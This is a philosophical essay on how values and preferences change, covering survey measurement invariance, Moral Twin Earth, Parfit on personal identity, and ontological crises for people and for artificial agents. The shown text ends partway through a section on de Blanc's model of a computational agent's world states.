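| Neither | All four tie |

A person motivated only by sweetness prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. If health begins to motivate her too, she reverses that preference, even if she has learned nothing new about the cakes. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List 2009) contrasts this with the standard view, on which fundamental preferences never change and people revise their choices only when they get new information.

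Her ranking of two cakes reversed after the change, so no rescaling or shift turns her earlier utilities into her later ones. By the rule for gambles, the two functions represent different preferences. But if her values are the standing concerns that explain her preferences, we could identify them with the weighing relation, and then both functions express the same values. So two utility functions may express the same values even when they represent different preferences.

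Dietrich and List's model rules out some changes in preference, although, like Stigler and Becker's, it could seem able to explain any change after the fact, in its case by saying that some new property had become salient. For example, if a new property becomes salient and two options both lack it, the agent's preference between them must stay the same. Suppose Joan's love of quartets grew because she began to notice how the instruments answer one another. Her ranking of two unaccompanied songs, which both lack this property, shouldn't change for that reason. If it has changed, either some other property has begun to motivate her or the weighing relation wasn't stable.

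The model also does not specify what salience is. Dietrich and List mention attention, understanding, emotional response and simple awareness as possibilities, and these differ in what they imply about a person's values. A woman who forgets about her health at a party and a woman who has stopped caring about it will both reach for the sweet cake, and health is not among the considerations that motivate either of them. The first woman would probably put the cake back if a friend reminded her about her health.

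## How can a changed value be told from a changed use of words?

A friend's reminder could show whether the woman at the party had stopped caring about her health or only forgotten it. Someone comparing two surveys from ten years apart has less evidence. If people rate "tradition" higher in the later survey, they may care more about it, or they may be using the rating scale or the word differently. Psychologists have statistical tests for separating these possibilities. Philosophers have studied much the same problem by asking when two people who use a word differently are really disagreeing.

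### From 4 to 6

In *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976), Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager distinguished three kinds of change between two ratings. In alpha change, the attitude changes while the scale and the concept stay the same. In beta change, the person recalibrates the scale and so gives the same attitude a different rating. In gamma change, the person redefines the concept, so the two ratings measure different things.

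Suppose Irena rates the importance of tradition in her life at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, spends a year in another city, and then rates it at 6. If she has grown more attached to tradition, this is alpha change. If her attachment is the same but now seems strong to her because she has met people who keep no customs at all, it is beta change. If "tradition" used to mean going to church and now means cooking her grandmother's recipes, it is gamma change.

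One way to separate alpha from beta change is a then-test, in which Irena rates her earlier attitude again using the scale as she understands it now. She says the 4 should have been 5.5. Her ratings rose by 6 − 4 = 2 points. If 5.5 is right, 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 of this is alpha change and 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 is beta change, so only a quarter of the apparent change is real.

But the 5.5 depends on Irena's memory. Suppose her attachment a year ago was really 4.5 on the scale she uses now. Then the real change is 1.5 and the recalibration 0.5, so three quarters of the apparent change is real. The then-test understates the real change, and overstates the recalibration, by however much she overestimates her old attachment. We can't work out the size of this error from the numbers 4, 5.5 and 6.

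Such errors can also run in a predictable direction. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross asked students to recall how they had rated their own study skills some weeks before. Students who had since taken a study-skills course remembered their ratings as worse than they had been, while students still on the waiting list showed no such bias. Because the students were trying to recall their original answers, recalibration can't easily explain the result. If Irena thinks of herself as someone who has always loved tradition, she may well err the other way and rate her past attachment as closer to her present one than it was.

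Medical researchers use then-tests because illness can change what patients regard as a good or bad state of health. *Item response theory and factor analysis* describes a then-test with 381 breast cancer patients. Six months after surgery, recalibration was statistically significant on 11 of the 22 aspects of life in the questionnaires. Patients with a high quality of life tended to rate it slightly lower in retrospect, and patients with a low one slightly higher. Chance variation in the original ratings could produce the same pattern, since a patient who first answered on an unusually good day would probably give a more ordinary rating later.

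A then-test doesn't help with gamma change. If Irena now thinks of recipes when she hears "tradition", her 5.5 may accurately report how much she used to care about recipes, but the question wasn't about recipes.

### Loadings and intercepts

Answers to several questions can reveal a change of concept that a single rating would hide. Suppose a questionnaire asks about religious observance, family customs and respect for elders. If people who give one of these a high rating tend to give the others high ratings too, researchers can explain this by supposing that each person values tradition to some degree, η, which they don't observe directly. The usual model of a person's answer y to question i is:

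yᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

The loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises when η rises by one. The intercept τᵢ is the expected answer of someone whose η is zero, and εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer. Measurement invariance means that parts of this model stay the same across groups or dates, and it has three grades.

| Grade | What stays the same | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
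| Configural | Which questions go with which values | The broad structure of people's values |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How a value relates to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the value |

Comparing average answers between countries requires scalar invariance. Suppose the answer to the question about family customs is 1 + 0.8η in one country and 2 + 0.8η in another, perhaps because people in the second country think it rude to seem indifferent to their families. If η is 3 in both countries, the average answers are 3.4 and 4.4. People in the second country seem to value tradition more, although both groups value it equally.

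Oort (2005), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, applied this approach to the same people at two dates. A response shift is a change in someone's frame of reference that makes earlier and later answers hard to compare. The researcher first finds a model that fits both dates, then requires the loadings and intercepts to be equal across them. If the fit becomes clearly worse, these requirements are relaxed one at a time to find which ones caused the misfit. According to *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*, if a loading is zero at only one date, people have reconceptualised the value. If a loading is above zero at both dates but differs in size, they have reprioritised the value's parts. If an intercept has changed, they have recalibrated their answers. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response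 shift* states that any change in the average of η that remains after allowing for these shifts indicates "true" change.

If the loading for religious observance fell from 0.8 to 0 while the one for family customs rose from 0.5 to 0.8, Oort's method would classify the first change as a reconceptualisation of tradition and the second as a reprioritisation of what remained. It would count neither as true change. This makes sense for a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment worked and regards patients' shifting priorities as a nuisance, but less so in a study of values, where a change in priorities may be what the researcher is looking for. A loading is also an imperfect measure of priority. If everyone in a village cares intensely about family customs, their answers to that question will hardly vary, and the loading may be close to zero.

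The method also can't detect intercept shifts that are proportional to the questions' loadings. Suppose the loadings are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the average answers rise by 1, 1 and 0.5. η may have risen by 1, or it may be unchanged while the three intercepts rose by those amounts. The two accounts fit the data equally well, much as opposite accounts of Ruth's values both fitted her phone calls. Researchers normally assume that at least some questions have kept their intercepts, which is plausible when the questions are varied, but they can't confirm this from the answers alone.

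### Nineteen values in 49 groups

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used questionnaires about values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested a version with 57 short descriptions of what a person considers important in life, three for each of 19 values. Respondents rate how much each person described is like them, without seeing the word "values". Researchers gave this version to 53,472 people in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. A native speaker translated each translation back into English, and Schwartz asked for revisions until he was satisfied.

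Schwartz and Cieciuch measured how well their models fitted the answers with an index on which 1 is a perfect fit. By the rule they used, the index should fall by no more than 0.01 with each stricter grade of invariance. For the "conservation" values, which include tradition, conformity and security, it fell from 0.940 at the configural grade to 0.933 at the metric grade, which is within the limit, and then to 0.865 at the scalar grade, which is far outside it. We can therefore ask whether valuing tradition is associated with being older in both Poland and Peru, but a higher average in Peru wouldn't show that Peruvians value tradition more. None of the four broad types of values reached scalar invariance, as Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected when comparing so many groups of people.

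The results were worst for achievement, power over people and power over resources. The model that treats these as separate values fitted less well in poorer countries, with a correlation of 0.55 between a country's level of development and the fit. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people living with scarcity have less reason to distinguish one kind of self-interest from another. If so, a questionnaire that separates these values makes finer distinctions than they do.

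Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that the other values have virtually the same meaning in all 49 groups, which goes a little beyond the statistics. Equal loadings show that the answers are related to one another in the same way in each group, but Vera's and Ivo's rankings of pleasure, numbness and pain also had the same structure, even though they wanted opposite things. The wording of the questions makes such a drastic mismatch unlikely here, but a milder one is quite possible. People in Oman and Iceland may both consider their customs very important while having very different customs in mind. Whether they then share a value depends on whether we describe it as "keeping our customs" or name the customs.

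Comparisons over time are no more reliable. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* analysed 374,565 answers to a shorter version of the questionnaire in the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2024. Of the 35 countries that took part more than once, only 17 showed metric invariance over time. The model also fitted less well in later years, and the basic structure of the values changed. In the other 18, a rise in the rating for tradition could reflect a change in how the questions relate to the value. The survey draws a new sample each time, so even where the measurement is stable, a rise may come from younger people replacing older people who have died, rather than from individuals changing their minds.

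How strict the test should be is also a matter of judgement. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that earlier studies of the shorter questionnaire could distinguish only seven values, which reached metric but not scalar invariance. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* allowed small differences between countries instead of requiring exact equality. By that standard, openness to change was comparable in almost every round of the survey, but conservation was comparable only across some of the countries. A review of personality tests, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, accepts partial scalar invariance, in which only some of the questions have the same intercepts across groups. It considers comparisons of conservation valid but not comparisons of openness to change, which is nearly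 the opposite result.

### Moral Twin Earth

In all these tests, a change in what goes with a word counts as evidence that its meaning has changed. A thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons casts doubt on this. It adapts Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which the inhabitants call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ. If we say "Water is H₂O" and they say "Water is not H₂O", we aren't disagreeing, because their word refers to a different liquid.

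In *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991), Horgan and Timmons argued against Richard Boyd's view that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates people's use of it, much as H₂O regulates our use of "water". They imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where a different property regulates the use of "right". Suppose that on Earth, people's use of the word depends on whether an act has the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, where people feel guilt more keenly and sympathy less, it depends on whether the act conforms to certain duties. A woman promises a dying man that she will give his savings to his golf club, then gives them to a hospital. We say she did the right thing, and people on Moral Twin Earth say she didn't. On Boyd's view, both statements could be true, because they are about different properties.

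Horgan and Timmons thought that most of us would say instead that we and the twins disagree about what is right. They explained this by saying that the twins use "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to judge what others have done. This practical role, rather than the property the word tracks, would then determine the topic.

Boyd's defenders and others have replied in several ways:

- David Copp argued in 2000 that we could properly translate the twins' word as "right" even if it didn't mean quite the same, because translators often have to settle for the nearest word.
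- Some realists hold that both words refer to the most natural property in the area, so that one of the two planets is simply mistaken. This is like the remedy that Elliott considered for Lewis's theory.
- Janice Dowell objected in 2016 that our intuitions about what a word means are good evidence only for a language we speak, and nobody speaks the twins' language.
- David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that people can disagree without meaning the same thing. Two sports fans may agree about every race that the horse Secretariat ran and still argue about whether he was an athlete, because they disagree about how the word should be used.

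Plunkett and Sundell's reply does most to weaken the inference from disagreement to shared meaning. We and the twins could use "right" for different properties and still disagree about what to do with a dead man's savings. But Horgan and Timmons's example still matters for gamma change. If people in one country stop associating tradition with religion, the loadings would change in the same way whether they had given the word "tradition" a new meaning or changed their minds about what being faithful to the past requires.

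### Barring the word

David Chalmers proposed a more practical test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). We bar the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything that is part of the same dispute. William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. If we bar "go round", everyone agrees that he is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and that he is never behind it. The two sides have nothing left to disagree about, so the dispute was verbal.

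The test can miss a real disagreement if people have no other words to state it in. Chalmers thinks that a few concepts may be so basic that we can't restate disputes about them in other terms. "Ought" is a possible example. If we bar "right", the people of the two planets can still argue about what the woman ought to have done. If we also bar "ought", "should" and every similar word, they may have no way to continue the argument, but it wouldn't follow that they agree.

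P. F. Strawson worried about the opposite mistake, of treating a new question as an old one. Rudolf Carnap had recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones, as zoologists did when they adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales. In 1963, Strawson objected that giving an exact scientific substitute to someone puzzled by an everyday concept only changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

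Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but worse for some of them than a specialised tool. That is a good reply for zoologists, who want to classify animals, but it doesn't help the man with the sigh, because nobody has shown that the textbook serves his purpose. Herman Cappelen's *Fixing Language* (2018) offers a different defence, that topics are coarser than meanings, so people can keep talking about the same thing while the meaning of their word changes somewhat. It is hard to say how much the meaning can change before they are talking about something else.

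### Greta's freedom

Suppose that at 25, Greta says freedom means that nobody interferes with what you do, and rates its importance at 4 out of 7. At 45, she says it means having real options and rates it at 6. She lives in a village without a bus. No law stops people who have no car from taking jobs in the nearby town, but they can't get there. The council is thinking of running a bus and paying for it with a tax. Here are two histories that fit her ratings:

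| | Greta renamed a concern | Greta's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| Her view of the bus at 25 | For it, in the name of "opportunity" | Against it, because the tax interferes with people |
| Her view of the bus at 45 | For it, in the name of "freedom" | For it, in the name of "freedom" |
| What "freedom" goes with in her answers | Changes | Changes |
| What she says when we bar "freedom" | Stays the same | Changes |

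According to both families of tests, we should not subtract 4 from 6. In Oort's terms, Greta has reconceptualised freedom, although his method would need answers from many people like her to detect this. A then-test would not help, because we could not tell whether she was re-rating non-interference or real options. Chalmers would have the younger and the older Greta argue about the bus without using the word "freedom". If they agree, she has only renamed a concern. Psychologists could check this with a questionnaire that includes the bus but leaves out "freedom", similar to Schwartz's descriptions of people. The two families of tests agree here, and framing experiments are another reason to ask the question in several wordings.

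If the younger and the older Greta do disagree about the bus, we have to check whether they believe the same facts. Perhaps she once thought that the villagers could easily get lifts. If she would still have opposed the bus after learning that they couldn't, the difference is in what she cares about. The change in how she uses "freedom" may even have caused the change in her values. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), Charles Stevenson pointed out that people can redirect others' admiration by giving an admired word a new meaning while keeping its emotional force. Greta may have first valued "freedom", then accepted someone's claim that true freedom is having options, and only then started to care about buses.

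The tests give different answers about whether Greta's new concern is a new view of freedom or a different value with the old name. If the practical role of "freedom" fixes its topic, and "freedom" has always been what Greta demands first of any government, she has changed her mind about freedom. But "freedom" is closer to a thick concept than "right" is, and its role can't settle everything. If Greta started to call being well fed "freedom", we would say that she had changed the subject, however firmly she demanded it. An old friend might make the same complaint, which is Strawson's, when she talks about the bus, because he asked whether the government was interfering with people and she told him when the buses run.

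Greta could answer him if she had only ever opposed interference because it closes off options. One test would have been to ask her, at 25, about a law requiring a permit to leave the village, issued immediately and free to everyone. Someone who cares about non-interference for its own sake would object to the permit, while someone who cares about options would merely find it silly. If Greta would have found it silly, her talk of real options expresses much the same concern as before, even if she once failed to see that this concern was a reason for the bus.

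Unless Greta wrote something down at the time, we have to rely on her memory of what she would have said, which is the same difficulty the then-test has. Even with a diary, each family of methods has to assume that something hasn't changed. The survey researcher assumes that some questions have kept their meaning and intercepts. The philosopher who bars the word "freedom" assumes that "interfere" and "permit" mean the same to Greta at both ages, although at 45 she may say that poverty interferes with people's lives. We can bar "interfere" as well and ask about fines and policemen, but we can't bar every word and still ask her a question. Varied questions help, because it would be a strange coincidence if their meanings had all shifted together, but neither method can rule that out from the answers alone.

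## Do things keep their value when they turn out to be made of something else?

Greta's difficulty was what she meant by "freedom", but a value can also come into doubt when every word has kept its meaning. Suppose Ruth wants Joan to be happy, and neuroscientists find that Joan's happiness consists in a certain pattern of activity in Joan's brain. This is a discovery about what Ruth wants, not about her wanting it. Ruth tries to picture the neurons firing and finds that she doesn't care about them at all. She could conclude that the neurons matter after all, because they are Joan's happiness, or that Joan's happiness matters less than she thought, because it is only neurons.

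Most people would find the second conclusion absurd. But a well-known argument about their own continued existence, which they value at least as highly, has much the same form.

### Parfit's surgeons

*The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes a machine that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body, while a second machine builds a perfect copy on Mars. The copy seems to remember the traveller's whole life. Some people would say the traveller has reached Mars, and others that the traveller has died and been replaced by a replica. Parfit thinks it matters much less who is right than either side believes.

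He assumes that we have no souls, which might have settled the matter. A person's existence then just consists in the existence of a body and the occurrence of various thoughts, experiences and other events. He doesn't mean that people are unreal. A statue just consists in a lump of bronze, and there are still statues. Some Buddhist texts go further, and one that Parfit quotes grants that actions and their consequences exist but denies that the person who acts does. Anyone who accepts this can reach Parfit's conclusion quickly, because there is no personal identity left to matter. Parfit thinks we are right to say that there were never any witches, only persecuted women, but that we should admit that nations and people exist. So he needs an argument that something real doesn't matter:

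1. Being the same person over time just consists in certain other facts.
2. When a fact just consists in others, any rational or moral importance must belong to those others.
3. So personal identity can't be important. What matters must be one or more of the facts in which it consists.

Suppose, as in one of Parfit's cases, that every cell in Joan's brain has a defect that will eventually kill her. Surgeons can replace the cells with healthy replicas in a hundred operations, swapping a hundredth of her brain each time, or they can remove all the old parts before inserting the new ones. Someone who thinks a person lasts as long as her brain does will say that Joan survives the first procedure, as a ship survives having its planks replaced a few at a time, but dies in the second. Yet the person who wakes up has the same new cells and the same memories in either case. The procedures differ only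 in the order in which the surgeons remove and insert the parts. Parfit thinks this difference can't matter in itself, so if Joan's ceasing to exist consists only in this difference, it doesn't matter either.

Parfit concludes that survival matters because of the psychological links that normally come with it. Suikkanen explains in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that these links include memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character. A person is strongly connected to someone in the future if they share at least half as many direct links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next, and overlapping chains of strong connection make up psychological continuity. Unlike identity, the direct links weaken by degrees. Parfit found that accepting this made him less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people's.

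His other main argument doesn't depend on the second premise. People have survived losing the use of half their brain. Suppose that each half of Joan's could support ordinary mental life, and that surgeons destroy one half and transplant the other into a body just like hers. The person who wakes up would be Joan. Now suppose that they transplant both halves into different bodies. The two people who wake up can't both be Joan, because they are different people, and nothing could make her one rather than the other. Yet each has the same relation to the old Joan as the single survivor had. Parfit concludes that even in the first case, this relation contained everything that matters.

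One can resist this argument by denying that a relation's value depends only on the relation itself. A print comes from the engraver's plate in the same way whether the plate produces one print or a thousand, but collectors care how many there are. Still, hardly anyone who thought about the double transplant would consider it as bad as an ordinary death, which suggests at least that identity isn't the only thing that matters.

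### Arguing from above

Mark Johnston, a philosopher at Princeton, called Parfit's first argument an "argument from below" and proposed arguing from above instead. On that approach, the order in which the surgeons work may be trivial in itself, but it would matter a great deal because Joan's life depends on it. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, points out that Parfit's argument can be reversed this way unless Parfit has a further reason to think the lower-level difference doesn't matter.

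Kowalczyk adds an example in which we would probably argue from above. Suppose pain turned out to be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker, because they have a coating of myelin. Nobody who considered the coating by itself would think it mattered. But if only the uncoated fibres produced pain, we would decide that the coating mattered very much.

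Johnston also thought that Parfit's argument proved too much. If everything is physical, then every fact just consists in facts about fundamental particles. The position of an electron doesn't matter to anyone in itself, so by the second premise nothing matters. Johnston took this as a reason to reject the premise. Wholes often matter when their parts don't, as a tune can be worth hearing though none of its notes is. Parfit could accept this, because the lower-level facts include the order of the notes as well as the notes themselves. He only has to deny that the order matters because it lets us call them a tune.

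Parfit gives examples in which arguing from above looks worse. Suppose brain damage has left a man permanently unconscious, but his heart is still beating. If it is good to be alive, and his beating heart makes it true that he is alive, then it seems we should hope his heart keeps beating for as long as possible. Parfit thinks we should instead ask whether there is anything good about a heart beating in a man who will never wake. Many people would agree with Parfit about the heart and with Kowalczyk about the nerve fibres, so we need to know how the two cases differ.

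### Copses and seasickness

Parfit replies to Johnston that "just consists in" can describe two relations. If I know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and someone tells me that there is a copse there, I learn only that "copse" is a word for such a group of trees. Parfit thinks that personal identity is like this. Someone who knew all the facts about physical and psychological continuity, and understood the concept of a person, could work out all the facts about identity. Any remaining question would be about language. But no one could work out all the relevant facts about Joan just from knowing how the particles in her body move and understanding our concepts. Parfit's second premise covers only the first relation, so it doesn't imply that nothing matters.

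He calls the principle behind this "realism about importance", meaning that reality matters, not how we describe it. If a patient asks whether she will be in pain during an operation, she is asking what will happen. If a ferry passenger knows she will be seasick and asks whether seasickness counts as pain, she is only asking about a word. It would be odd for her to dread the crossing more because the answer was yes.

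This explains the difference between the heart and the nerve fibres rather well. We already know what is happening to the unconscious man, and deciding whether to call him alive adds nothing to that knowledge. But even if we knew everything about the coating on a nerve fibre and understood the word "pain" perfectly, we would still have to discover whether it hurts when the fibre fires.

It is less certain that identity is like the copse. Johnston told The ORB that what we essentially are is a very difficult theoretical and empirical question. He also said that we apply words using rough criteria that work in ordinary cases, such as "birds can fly", rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. If he is right, understanding the word "person" may not be enough to tell us whether Joan survives having her whole brain replaced at once. Parfit agrees that biologists might have to discover whether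 some strange process in an animal was growth or reproduction, and so whether it was still the same animal. But he denies that anything like this remains to be discovered once we know exactly what the surgeons did. I think Johnston has to say what else there could be to discover. Even if Parfit is right about identity, though, his argument doesn't apply to most of what people value, including happiness.

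### Warmth in a world of particles

So Parfit gives Ruth no reason to care less about Joan's happiness when it turns out to be neural activity, but he also gives her no reason to care about the neural activity. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on a reference site for mathematics and artificial intelligence, proposes that if X turns out to be composed of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X unless some other consideration gives us reason not to. By default, then, Ruth should care about the neural activity.

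The entry's example is an imaginary version of our species that values warmth for its own sake. These people want the world to be warm and wouldn't be content just to feel warm, in the same way that we want our friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Scientists then prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Some people might react with horror, concluding that there is no heat, only particles with no temperature, and that the warmth they felt was an illusion. Others might conclude that heat is made up of the motion of particles, and that there is as much of it as before. People who take this second view still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

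The entry openly presents this as a claim about what we should value, which no experiment could establish. The horrified reaction also rests on such a claim, because although physicists can show that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe, they can't show that only basic ingredients are worth caring about.

Arbital also offers an explanation for Ruth's indifference to neurons. Our feelings attach automatically to the picture of the world we are born with, in which warmth has no parts, but not to the pictures we learn from science. We can see that a sock is its woven threads, so nobody grieves to learn that she is wearing only threads. We can't see happiness in a diagram of neurons because our imaginations are limited. The entry suggests making a habit of picturing warmth whenever we picture fast-moving particles, and denies that this is self-deception.

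If this is right, it also casts some doubt on Parfit's method. He asks us to consider the order of the surgeons' work on its own and notice that it doesn't seem to matter, but that may be because the description contains no word that moves us. Parfit suspects the opposite, that words like "kill" and "I" move us too much. He ends his essay by redescribing his death as the fact that, after a certain time, no thoughts or experiences will be connected in certain ways with his present ones, and he remarks that his death then seems to disappear. A redescription that made Joan's happiness seem to disappear wouldn't be evidence that it had gone. So the relief Parfit describes isn't much evidence about death, and he needs the argument about language as well.

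### The confused agent's two ways out

The entry distinguishes three agents. The first has always loved warmth, has just learned that it is disordered kinetic energy, and doesn't know what to feel. The second has erased all feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The third feels about disordered kinetic energy exactly as people used to feel about warmth.

The first agent wants to end her confusion, but wanting to be coherent doesn't settle how she should do it. The second and third agents are both coherent, and neither wants to become the other. Telling the second that heat is valuable would be like telling us that paperclips are. Telling the third to stop caring about heat would be just as ineffective. So the case for rescuing warmth has to appeal to the feelings the confused agent still has. The entry's main argument is that it doesn't seem sensible to end up assigning zero value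 to everything.

That is a good reason not to treat every value as the second agent does, but a weaker reason to keep any particular value. If the confused agent stopped valuing only warmth, she could still care about her friends and her garden, and her utility function would be far from zero. Her reason for keeping warmth in particular has to be that it still matters to her. According to the entry, people may be lucky that they can't rewrite their own minds, because someone who had decided that warmth was worthless would still enjoy a fire and might be persuaded otherwise.

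Wei Dai, a writer on the forum LessWrong, is less confident that rescue will succeed. In the post *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, he asks why we should expect everything to come out morally normal. Evolution put together our everyday picture of the world piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to carry our values over to a picture based on physics. If there isn't, anyone who dislikes moral arbitrariness might be right to feel some despair. Dai doesn't claim to have shown this, and the worry is weaker for some values, such as the value we place on heat, which had something obvious to carry over to.

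### Chilli and fire

The question is harder if people have been using "warmth" for two things. Suppose they valued the warmth of a chilli pepper and the warmth of a fireplace, and thought they were the same. A fire raises the temperature of whatever is near it. A chilli contains capsaicin, which activates nerve receptors that also respond to heat, but it doesn't make the mouth any hotter. One value has turned out to have two physical bases, much as "jade" turned out to cover two minerals.

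According to Arbital, both kinds inherit the value by default. The entry allows that the discovery might change how people feel about chillies or fires, but it doesn't say when their feelings should change. Kim's treatment of jade can't settle this, because it is about evidence. He thought that a finding about jadeite gave us no evidence about nephrite, but a woman who loves her green bracelet needn't love it less when she learns which of the two it is.

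I think it depends on why people valued warmth. If they valued the feeling, a chilli and a fire both provide it, and the difference in chemistry is no reason to prefer either. If they valued warmth for thawing frozen hands, chillies never helped, and people who carried them up mountains for that purpose were mistaken. If they wanted the world to be warm, as in the original example, chillies also fail, because eating one only makes the world seem warmer. In the last two cases, people should stop valuing chillies as warmth, but their values haven't changed. They have learned that chillies don't provide what they wanted, just as Ruth dropped the surprise party when she learned that Joan detests surprises. Someone might also find that she likes the burn of a chilli for its own sake, and that she had been using "warmth" for two different things she valued.

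A difference in what two things are made of is a reason to value them differently only if it leads to a difference in something the person already cared about. Suppose Joan's calm after a long walk and her calm after a pill turn out to be different processes in her brain. That alone gives her no reason to prefer either. If she learns that the calm from the pill makes her indifferent to her friends, she has a reason to prefer the walk, but she could have learned this without any neuroscience.

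A reason to value something can also come from a false theory. Suppose someone prized chillies only because he thought they contained a little fire. When he learns that they don't, he loses his reason for prizing them, even if they taste the same. He may find that he still likes them, but it would be reasonable if he didn't.

### What would you have thought if you had always known?

Arbital suggests working out how a value should survive a discovery by imagining that you grew up knowing the truth and that nobody had told you to be upset about it. Children who learned early that heat was moving particles would presumably still love warm rooms and see no problem. Likewise, a good account of moral responsibility in a world governed by physical laws should look like something you would have taken for granted.

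The test helps separate a change of value from mere shock. It also helps when an explicit theory has led someone astray. A person who believed that a fluid called caloric was what made warmth good might, on learning that caloric doesn't exist, look for whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity. If he had always known this, he would never have taken an interest in fluids. The entry recommends that he go back to his original liking for warmth and attach it to what heat really is. In the entry's contrasting example, Alice believes in private property and starts to worry because her belongings are made of atoms. Her belief never depended on a theory of what objects are made of, so she can simply decide that people can own atoms.

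A different upbringing would change more than a person's factual beliefs. One commenter on Wei Dai's *Beware Selective Nihilism* (2012) had no distaste for teleporting and thought this was probably because of *Star Trek*. Another had watched the same programme and still felt a visceral aversion to the idea. Carl Shulman suggested that viewers accept the teleporter because it looks like instant travel, and would react very differently if it slowly burned the passenger to ashes and grew a copy in a vat. Children who grew up watching different versions would know the same facts about teleporters, but might well form opposite views about using one.

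The test can also count against values that few people would want to lose. Arbital's discussion of which moral theories to preserve notes that the idea of equal rights may owe much to the belief that God created all souls equal. People who had always known there were no such souls might never have arrived at the idea. That doesn't mean someone who has it now should give it up.

A more reliable version of the test would use many imagined upbringings instead of one. If Ruth and Joan became friends, Ruth would want Joan to be happy after almost any upbringing, whatever she had learned at school about neurons. Her attitude to teleporters would depend on her upbringing. The test therefore gives a firm answer about happiness, which few people doubted, and a much less firm one about survival.

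### Dropping one value at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, wrote a post discussing physical continuity, the kind that a destructive teleporter would break. Wei Dai read the post as arguing that it is crazy to value this continuity because it doesn't exist at the level of fundamental physics. Wei Dai replied that pain and happiness don't seem to exist at that level either. People mostly agree about which objects are continuations of which, except in exotic cases, and nobody expects a simple definition of continuity in terms of physics. The same is true of pain and happiness. Wei Dai used the term "selective nihilism" for discarding one value on grounds that would count equally against the rest, and warned that people can do this without noticing.

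Yudkowsky answered that he still cared about continuity, but had moved his concern to continuity of cause or pattern when the idea that particles keep their identity turned out to be nonsense. Parfit could say something similar, since he moved the importance of identity to psychological connections. Another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, defended dropping a value in some cases, depending on whether the thing valued reduces to physics. He argued that pain may reduce to something physical while some talk of physical continuity may reduce to nothing, in which case it is consistent to keep caring about pain but not about that kind of continuity.

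The distinction is a good one, but Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky had ruled out only the account of physical continuity that requires the same particles to persist. Parfit's ship seems to support this. It remains the same ship after its crew have replaced every plank, so its continuity doesn't depend on keeping the same particles. Physical continuity may therefore reduce to something respectable, such as gradual replacement, though that wouldn't settle whether it is worth caring about.

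Parfit's own case against identity is also selective, since he still cares about pain. But his reason for dismissing identity doesn't obviously apply to pain. He thinks that whether an injured insect is in pain is a question about what is happening, while whether Joan survives the second procedure is a question about what to call her. Someone might reject this distinction, but it would at least explain why identity stops mattering and pain doesn't. Saying that identity isn't fundamental doesn't explain the difference, because Joan's happiness isn't fundamental either.

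Wei Dai advises keeping all our apparent values until we understand better how to handle such discoveries, because someone who wrongly discards a value may live without it for so long that she can't recover it. He thinks that people naturally value both physical and psychological continuity, which go together in ordinary life but would be separated by a teleporter, much as the warmth of chillies turned out to be separate from the warmth of fires. Someone who keeps both values may have to trade one against the other. If Joan's surgeons could offer only the second procedure, she would have to choose between the few years her own brain would last and several decades for someone with her memories and her affection for Ruth. If she followed Wei Dai's advice, she would give some weight to keeping her own brain, but she would still have to decide how much.

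## What becomes of a value when the new vocabulary has no exact counterpart?

Heat and happiness both have counterparts in a scientific picture of the world. A value is harder to carry over when the new picture contains nothing that quite matches what someone valued. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of a devout Christian who helps the poor, goes to church every Sunday and chooses an occupation that the Bible approves of. Then she stops believing in God. She may still want to help the poor, and may now justify this by appeal to decency or the common good. It is harder to say what becomes of her wish for an approved occupation. She can still check jobs against the Bible, but she no longer believes it has divine authority.

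If she would have helped the poor even if the Bible had never mentioned them, only her justification has changed. If she helped them purely to obey God, her wish to obey no longer refers to anything, and any concern she now has for the poor is new. People usually work through such changes slowly and untidily. De Blanc wanted a procedure that an artificial agent could follow. Programmers state the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world, so an agent that adopts a different model can't plan until it knows how to value the new model's states.

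### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Both the new state and the reading may also depend partly on chance.

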